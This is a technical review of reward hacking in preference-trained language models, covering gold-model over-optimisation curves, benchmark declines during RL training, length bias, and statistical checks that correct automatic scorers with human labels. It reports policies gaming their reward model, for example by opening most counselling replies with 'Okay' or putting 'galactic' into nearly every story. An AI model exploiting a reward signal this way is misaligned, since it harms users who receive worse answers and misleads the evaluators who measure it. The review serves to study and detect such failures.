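Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the gold model. They trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 of its preferences, then used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In many runs, the gold score rose and then fell as the number of responses increased. The pattern was clearer with fewer training pairs or with 25% of the labels reversed.

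Not every run followed that pattern. In some, the gold score fell from the start, so choosing a response at random would have been better than using the reward model. In others, it fell or stayed flat and then recovered at large n. Testing a scorer at only one level of optimisation can therefore be misleading.

The team compares the usual pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. In their simplest example, the training reward x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true reward is proportional to x¹²(1 − x). The true reward increases with x until x = 0.92, then falls to zero at x = 1. On a scale where the highest possible true reward is 1, the average true reward is 0.19 for a random response, 0.68 for the response with the highest training reward out of 12, and 0.32 for the one with the highest out of 80. The reward model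 ranks most responses correctly, but choosing from a large sample mainly selects responses in the top few percent, which it ranks in the wrong order.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and newer training reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of preference pairs, M, from 600 to 300,000 and chose among up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score that each reward model reached followed

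a + b√(log M).

The square root of log M increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 pairs, and by 7% between 20,000 and 86,000, roughly the training set sizes for RM-Base and RM-Test. For the smallest reward model, a curve in the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation and a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the data barely distinguish the two. A straight line in M explained only 57.1%.

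Aouad and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the gain in true reward, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL divergence allowed in the optimisation, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the limit depends only on the data, so optimising further can't raise it and may reduce the true reward. The experiments covered only the selection and reweighting of existing responses, and the result still has to be tested with human preferences and trained policies.

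### Rising rewards and falling benchmarks

Other researchers look for over-optimisation without a gold reward model by training a policy on a reward model and checking whether the policy's results on a separate benchmark fall while the reward rises. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this for clinical counselling and creative writing in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. For counselling, the reward model learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the benchmark was MindEval, which tests mental health support conversations. For writing, the reward model learned from human preferences between stories, and the benchmark was EQ-Bench Creative Writing.

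They also tested a method called Dynalize, in which a language model regularly reads some of the policy's responses and describes bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then checks each new response for these habits, and each one it finds lowers the reward.

| Task and training | Best benchmark result | Average benchmark result, steps 150–200 | Average reward model score, steps 150–200 |
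|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward did worse on the benchmark. Anyone comparing the policies only by the reward model's scores would have picked the wrong one, and could make the same mistake with a scorer trained on similar preferences.

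With the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. By the end of training, almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The counselling replies also worsened mainly in style. Between the best checkpoint and the end of training, the MindEval score for communication quality fell from 3.29 to 2.52, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

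A standard scorer can't detect this kind of repetition, because it scores each response separately. Opening one reply with "Okay" is harmless, and so is writing one story about a galactic empire. The repetition is visible only across many responses, so researchers should compare the policy's responses with each other as well as check their scores.

Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but the policy still exploited it. This suggests that correcting known errors doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise against, since the policy can find others. The benchmarks are also only estimates of quality and could share some preferences with the penalties, but the decline under the reward model alone doesn't depend on the penalties.

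### Using one reward model as both teacher and judge

Researchers sometimes deliberately use the same reward model for training and evaluation. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) used the reward model Nemotron-4-340B-RM as a "Ground-Truth Judge" to compare training algorithms. Policies based on Llama 3 wrote several responses to each of 120,000 prompts. Nemotron's scores determined the preferred response in each training pair, and Nemotron also scored the trained policies' responses to separate prompts.

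The team distinguishes an "Ideal Goal", such as a helpful and honest assistant, from a "Formalized Goal", such as the choices of human annotators or the scores of a reward model. Its experiments measure how well an algorithm achieves the formalised goal. Using the same judge for the training labels and the test helps here, because differences between the two can't affect the comparison. This let the team see, for example, that training on prompts like those in the test gave higher rewards than training on synthetic prompts. MT-Bench, a common chat benchmark, was too noisy to show any clear difference.

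The design can also reveal some overfitting. An algorithm such as DPO learns from a limited number of Nemotron's choices, so it could fit them too closely and score worse on new prompts.

The design can't show whether the responses are better by any standard other than Nemotron's. If Nemotron overrates long answers, an algorithm that makes the policy write longer answers will appear to be better. The ranking of algorithms might also change with an imperfect training reward model, because the algorithm that raises the reward fastest could be the first to pass the point where true quality peaks.

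### Length and formatting

Length bias is the best-measured weakness that reward models share. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) trained LLaMA-7B policies with PPO on reward models for three preference datasets: WebGPT comparisons; Stack, which uses votes on answers to technical questions; and RLCD, which contains synthetic pairs based on HH prompts.

To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the team grouped responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide. Within each band, they subtracted the starting policy's average reward from the trained policy's, then averaged these differences, weighting each band by its number of responses. The result estimates how much the reward would have risen without a change in length.

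| Preference set | Average length before and after training, in tokens | Reward gain | Gain at equal length | Share of the gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 100, 230 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |

By this estimate, length explains 98% of the gain on WebGPT comparisons, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is less certain because few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, length explained 84.9% of the gain. Length may explain less of the gain on Stack partly because responses there were already close to the length limit.

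Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response was to a target length. Simulated human judges, built from OpenAI models, preferred these policies to the starting policy 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63% of their comparisons with the starting policy. The learned reward models therefore did about as well as the length rule, although the judges may have favoured longer responses.

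Training the policy for length also changed its answers in other ways. On WebGPT, the length-trained policy's answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight ordinary responses averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The team suggests that the KL penalty prevented repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

Response length could also distort a comparison between policies. On WebGPT, rescaling the reward during training reduced the average response from 230 tokens to 128. The reward model scored the policy with shorter responses 0.30 points lower, which corresponds to a predicted 57% preference for the other policy. But simulated judges were almost evenly split, preferring the policy with shorter responses 49% of the time. A scorer with the same length bias as the reward model would have ranked the policy with longer responses clearly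 ahead.

Removing this preference is difficult because length helps predict human choices. In the Chatbot Arena data, always favouring the longer response agreed with almost 60% of votes. Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections to the reward models. The table gives accuracy, followed by the correlation between score and length.

| Reward model | WebGPT comparisons | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
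| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Trained on length-balanced pairs | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Trained on augmented data | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the pairs so that longer and shorter responses win equally often removed most of the correlation with length on two sets, but reduced accuracy by eight or nine points. On RLCD, it barely changed the correlation. Data augmentation worked better. It roughly halved the correlation on WebGPT without reducing accuracy, but a clear correlation remained on all three sets.

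Later researchers have built length corrections into the model or the training objective. Miao and colleagues describe a reward model with two output heads, designed to separate length from preference. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Smaller models in the same experiments relied more on length. Small scorers, such as OpenAssistant's DeBERTa models, may also do this, but the experiments didn't test separate reward models.

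Researchers have measured formatting less thoroughly. The preference leakage experiments showed that layout affects some LLM judges, but they didn't measure how much of a policy's reward gain comes from formatting, and Singhal and colleagues' estimate covers only length.

Adding more preference sets to a scorer's training data need not solve the problem. Pooling cancels errors that run in different directions, but a preference for length runs in the same direction in all three of Singhal and colleagues' sets, even though their labels come from human ratings, votes and synthetic pairs. If a reward model trained on set i alone gives length a weight of b_i, the pooled model's weight is roughly

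λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_K b_K,

where λ_i is the set's share of the pairs. This average can't be lower than the smallest b_i. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for HH, 0.7 for WebGPT comparisons and 0.6 for GPT-4-LLM. With the shares estimated earlier for RM-All, 56%, 12% and 32%, the pooled weight is about 0.56, which is higher than for HH alone.

These weights are invented, but their direction is plausible for RM-All. WebGPT comparisons produced the strongest correlation with length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, and GPT-4 tends to give higher ratings to long, detailed answers. RM-All may therefore overrate long responses more than RM-Test does, even though it was trained on more varied data.

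## How to check and correct the scores

A researcher can test whether a scorer such as RM-All overrates long answers, or answers like GPT-4's. The procedures below use responses that the policies have already written, so they don't require retraining any policy. The first four each test for a particular source of bias, and the last uses human labels to estimate the total bias.

### Searching for duplicates

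A duplicate search compares the test prompts and the policies' responses with the scorer's training pairs to find matches. The researcher then compares the policies again without the matching prompts. If one policy's lead clearly shrinks, the overlap probably contributed to that lead.

Exact copies are easy to find once the program ignores capitals, punctuation, spacing and speaker labels. To find near-copies, it can split each text into overlapping three-word sequences, then divide the number of sequences two texts share by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. "How do I get a wine stain out of a white shirt?" and the same question with "can" instead of "do" share 8 of 12 sequences, a similarity of 0.67. The researcher chooses a cut-off by reading some of the matches above and below it. RM-Test's 86,000 training prompts and the 4,664 test prompts form about 400 million pairs,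 but an index of sequences lets the program skip pairs that share none.

Conversations need a separate search on the user's first message, because two prompts can come from different points in the same conversation. If both the prompt and the response match, the scorer has learned a label for almost the same text it is scoring, so this matters more than a match on the prompt alone.

This method misses paraphrases. "What removes red wine from cotton?" shares no three-word sequence with the first question. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also counts exposure to "semantically related knowledge" as contamination, and searching for shared wording won't find all of it. Comparing embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, finds some paraphrases but also flags prompts that merely share a topic.

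The search also can't cover data that the developers haven't published, which usually includes the base model's pretraining text. If the preference pairs are unpublished, the researcher can compare the scorer's accuracy on old public pairs with its accuracy on newly labelled pairs of the same kind. Higher accuracy on the old pairs suggests that the scorer was trained on them, although the new pairs may just be harder.

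### Leaving out one preference set at a time

To find out which preference set causes a ranking, the researcher trains new scorers, each on the full mixture minus one set, and uses them to rescore the saved responses. Comparing the rankings shows which policies change order when a set is left out.

In the 2023 case, RM-All ranks Alpaca2-Golden, which imitated GPT-4's answers, above Alpaca2-RRHF, and RM-Test ranks them the other way round. Two more training mixtures would show whether GPT-4-LLM is the reason:

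| Training mixture | Expected leader if GPT-4-LLM is the cause | If WebGPT comparisons are the cause | If either set is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH and both other sets (RM-All) | Golden | Golden | Golden |
| HH and WebGPT comparisons | RRHF | Golden | Golden |
| HH and GPT-4-LLM | Golden | RRHF | Golden |
| HH only (RM-Test) | RRHF | RRHF | RRHF |

If RRHF leads with both of the new mixtures, it takes the two extra sets together to reverse the order.

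To compare the scorers, the researcher again divides a policy's average lead by the standard deviation of its leads on individual prompts, and trains several copies of each scorer with different random seeds. Five copies for each of the four mixtures would require 20 training runs of at most about 3,100 updates each.

Leaving out GPT-4-LLM also removes up to 95,000 pairs, and training on less data could itself change the ranking. Training a control scorer after removing the same number of pairs at random from the whole mixture would help separate the two effects.

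To separate GPT-4's role as a writer from its role as a rater, the researcher can drop only the pairs that contain GPT-4's answers and keep those in which GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's answers against OPT-IML's. If Golden's lead disappears, the scorer had probably learned to favour GPT-4's writing. If the lead remains, GPT-4's standards as a rater are a more likely explanation. The researcher again needs to control for the number of pairs.

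One changed ranking would be weak evidence of a general preference for GPT-4-like answers. If the preference is general, the same shift should appear for Alpaca-Golden and for answers that GPT-4 writes to the test prompts. Even then, the experiment would show only that GPT-4-LLM raises the scores of such answers. The higher scores would be correct if people like the answers just as much.

This check can't detect a preference that all the sets share, such as one for length, because the preference remains whichever set is left out. It also works poorly for the main set, HH, because a scorer trained without HH would be too inaccurate on HH prompts for its rankings to be useful. Zeng and colleagues' design, with one reward model for each set, has the same weakness when used to rank policies.

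### Comparing responses of equal length

For this check, the researcher needs the length of every response as well as its score. The simplest version sorts the prompts by which policy wrote more and calculates a win rate for each group. Suppose policy A beats policy B on 63% of 4,700 prompts:

| Length of A's response | Prompts | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% longer than B's | 3,250 | 72% |
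| Within 10% of B's | 980 | 50% |
| More than 10% shorter than B's | 470 | 28% |
| All prompts | 4,700 | 63% |

A has no lead when the responses are about equally long, give or take three points. It wins overall because it usually writes more.

The middle group may not be typical, however. Two policies tend to write similar amounts when a question has a short, obvious answer, and A's advantage could lie in harder questions. A regression uses all the prompts instead. It fits

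score difference = a + b × log(length of A's response / length of B's response),

where a estimates A's average lead at equal length and b the effect of length. The estimate depends on the assumption that this effect follows a logarithm, which may fail if one policy's responses are almost always much longer.

Neither version shows whether the scorer is wrong to reward the longer responses, because the extra text may contain useful information. A few human judgements on prompts from the first group would help check this. If people also choose A on about 72% of those prompts, the longer responses are probably better. If they choose A on half, the scorer is overrating length. Matching on length also does not correct for other surface features, such as headings and lists.

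### Using scorers with different base models and data

The researcher scores the same responses with several reward models that differ from one another, and from the training reward model, in base model and preference data. They should first check each model's accuracy on human-labelled pairs of responses similar to those it will score, because a near-random scorer will disagree with the others through noise alone. They then report each policy's lead on each scorer, divided by the standard deviation of that scorer's scores.

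Changing everything at once tests whether a result holds up, but it doesn't explain why scorers disagree. To find the cause, the researcher can train each of two base models on each of two preference sets. In the 2023 case, this would mean training LLaMA-7B and a model from another family on HH, and separately on a second set. If the ranking changes with the base model on both preference sets, the cause is probably something inherited from pretraining. If it changes with the preference set, the cause is more likely the labels or responses in that set.

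An LLM judge can be one of the scorers, as long as the researcher randomises the order of the two responses, as Pace and colleagues did with GPT-4. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* warns that relying on a single judge biases results towards that judge's style.

When dissimilar scorers agree, their result is less likely to be due to one dataset or one base model, but they could still all be making the same error.

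### Correcting a win rate with a small human sample

People don't have to judge every prompt to correct the scorer's result. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. For a win rate, the inputs are the scorer's verdict on every test prompt and human verdicts on a random sample of them. The output is

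corrected win rate = scorer's win rate on all prompts + (people's win rate − scorer's win rate, both on the labelled prompts).

The part in brackets estimates the scorer's bias and removes it. Suppose the scorer gives A a win rate of 63% on 4,700 prompts. On 100 labelled prompts, it gives A 64% and people give A 52%. The corrected figure is

63 + (52 − 64) = 51%.

The scorer's clear winner is now about level with its rival. The correction also has a standard error, which depends on how often the scorer and people disagree. Suppose they disagree on 30 of the 100 prompts. To produce a gap of 12 points, the scorer must have chosen A and people B on 21 of these, and the reverse on nine. Subtracting the scorer's verdict from the human one gives −1 on 21 prompts, +1 on nine and 0 on the other 70. The variance of these differences is 0.30 − 0.12², or about 0.286, and the standard error is

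√(0.286 / 100) = 5.3 points.

The scorer's sampling error over 4,700 prompts is 0.7 points, which adds almost nothing to the total error. The 100 human labels alone have a standard error of √(0.52 × 0.48 / 100), or 5.0 points. Adding the 4,700 scores has made the estimate slightly less precise, because each disagreement between the scorer and the human labels adds noise to the correction.

A weight can prevent this. With h for people's win rate on the labelled prompts, s for the scorer's on the same prompts, and S for the scorer's on all prompts, the weighted estimate is

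h + λ(S − s).

Setting λ = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves the scorer out. The best weight is roughly the covariance between the human and scorer verdicts divided by the variance of the scorer's verdicts. In the example, the human and scorer verdicts were both A on 43 prompts, so the covariance is 0.43 − 0.52 × 0.64, or 0.097. The scorer's variance is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.230, so the weight is about 0.42.

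| Estimate | A's win rate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer alone, 4,700 prompts | 63% | 0.7 | 62% to 64% |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 52% | 5.0 | 42% to 62% |
| Simple correction | 51% | 5.3 | 41% to 61% |
| Correction with the best weight | 51.6% | 4.6 | 43% to 61% |

Reaching a standard error of 4.6 without the scorer would take about 120 human labels, so the scorer's 4,700 verdicts add only as much precision as about 20 extra labels would. The sample is good evidence of bias, since the 12-point gap is more than twice its standard error, but it isn't enough to establish which policy people prefer.

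In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the weighted correction on six sets of machine translations with human ratings of every output. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 labelled examples and 800 unlabelled ones, then checked whether the intervals contained the difference measured on the full set. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained it only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human ratings alone.

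They used average ratings instead of win rates, an approach that would also suit a reward model. The researcher replaces the verdicts with differences in human ratings and differences in reward. These don't need to be on the same scale, because the weight converts one into the other.

The intervals are less reliable with very few labels. In simulations with heavy-tailed data, the usual test based on the corrected estimate gave too many false positives at small sample sizes. Gao, Sicilia and Shi therefore propose a permutation test, which avoids the normal approximation but assumes that the differences are symmetrical. Estimating the weight from the same labels can also make the interval slightly too narrow.

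### When the scorer saves labels

With many unlabelled prompts, the share of human labels that the scorer saves is approximately the squared correlation between human and scorer verdicts. In the example, the correlation is about 0.41 and the saving about 16%. If both people and the scorer choose each policy about half the time, the correlation is 1 − 2D, where D is the rate of disagreement. For 100 labelled prompts out of 4,700, the best weight then gives:

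| Disagreement with people | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision without the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 | 119 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 154 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 268 |
| 5% | 2.3 | 482 |

An automatic scorer can replace many human labels only if it agrees closely with people, or if the researcher assumes that its errors don't favour either policy. Under that assumption, RM-Test's scores on the HH test prompts were worth about 930 human labels. Without the assumption, adding the scores to a sample of 100 human labels would help only about as much as collecting 23 more labels.

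Human disagreement further limits how many labels a scorer can save. Even a scorer that always matched the majority preference would agree with a single annotator's label on perhaps 75% to 84% of HH pairs. With its scores, 100 labels would be about as informative as 135 to 180 labels alone. Having several people judge each prompt would raise this limit but use more of the labelling budget.

Measured savings are in the range that these figures suggest. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated win rates between pairs of models on Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, using three reward models and GPT-4 as scorers:

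| Scorer | Labels saved, Chatbot Arena | Labels saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 5.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 17.1% | 10.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 24.8% | 12.6% |
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |

For the fine-tuned versions, the team left out one language model at a time, trained the scorer on human comparisons between the others, and tested it on comparisons involving the missing model. The gains therefore carry over to models absent from the scorer's training data. But they depend on many existing labels, and the percentages don't include the cost of collecting them.

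Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, used GPT-4o-mini to judge about 16,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons and found that this increased the effective size of the human sample by 20% to 25%. In their experiment with models that predict the effects of protein mutations, as in the worked example, the simple correction did worse than human-quality measurements alone. The weighted version avoided this problem.

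Newer judges may not save many more human labels on this kind of data. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If GPT-5.2 and people each split their choices evenly between the two options, that agreement rate implies a saving of about 13% of human labels. The paper also describes a classifier trained to predict from the text where GPT-5.2 and people will agree, which could help identify GPT-5.2's more reliable verdicts.

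A researcher can predict the saving in human labels from a pilot sample, because it depends only on the correlation between the scorer's scores and the human labels. For a standard error of 2 points, a researcher needs about 625 human labels without a scorer and about 530 with one whose squared correlation is 0.16. Whether saving 95 labels justifies using the scorer depends on the price of the labels.

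### Choosing the prompts for people to judge

The correction works only if the labelled prompts are representative. Prompts chosen because two scorers disagree on them are unsuitable, since the correction would mostly measure the bias on unusual prompts. The researcher must either label a separate random sample or weight each labelled prompt by the inverse of its chance of selection. Boyeau and colleagues give versions of the method for samples that differ from the full set. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where earlier human votes influence which models people compare next.

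A correction for one pair of policies doesn't apply to another pair, because the scorer may be biased for or against a particular policy. Comparing every pair of the 2023 study's 18 policies on 100 prompts would take 15,300 human judgements, while rating each policy's responses separately would take 1,800 ratings, which could be used for all 153 pairs. The policies should answer the same prompts. In the translation data, using different inputs for the two systems increased the variance of the corrected estimates by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

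The correction also treats the annotators' judgements as right, so it can't detect their mistakes.

### Current practice and what to disclose

Researchers already use some of these checks. Skywork's developers removed prompts that overlapped with a benchmark, and recent translation research used several metrics to evaluate outputs selected by another metric. Combining scores with human labels is less common. Gao, Sicilia and Shi describe evaluation as typically human-only or automatic-only, even when a paper reports both. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* cites a growing number of papers that apply the correction to AI evaluation, but papers that develop the method don't show that it is used routinely.

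Two evaluations disclose limits in their own scoring. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of business decisions, relies on human experts and tests only one language model as an alternative judge. It reports that another group of experts would give different numbers, and that adding newer models becomes harder once the original experts are unavailable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of LLM judges, lists the data, sample, judge and scoring method for every run, and whether the team had committed to the analysis in advance. It also reports that no human audited the scoring decisions and identifies the results that depend on a single family of judges. These details show readers which findings need further checking, but they don't make the findings more accurate.

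Besides the test settings and standard errors, a paper that uses a held-out reward model should disclose:

- the scorer's base model and preference sets, with the size of each set;
- any pairs, prompts, writers, raters or base model that the scorer shares with the policies or the training reward model, and the result of a duplicate search;
- its accuracy on human-labelled pairs similar to the responses it scores;
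- each policy's average response length, and the comparison at equal length;
- the results from every scorer tried, including those that gave a different ranking;
- the number of human labels, how the team chose the prompts, how often people and the scorer agreed, and the corrected result with its interval.
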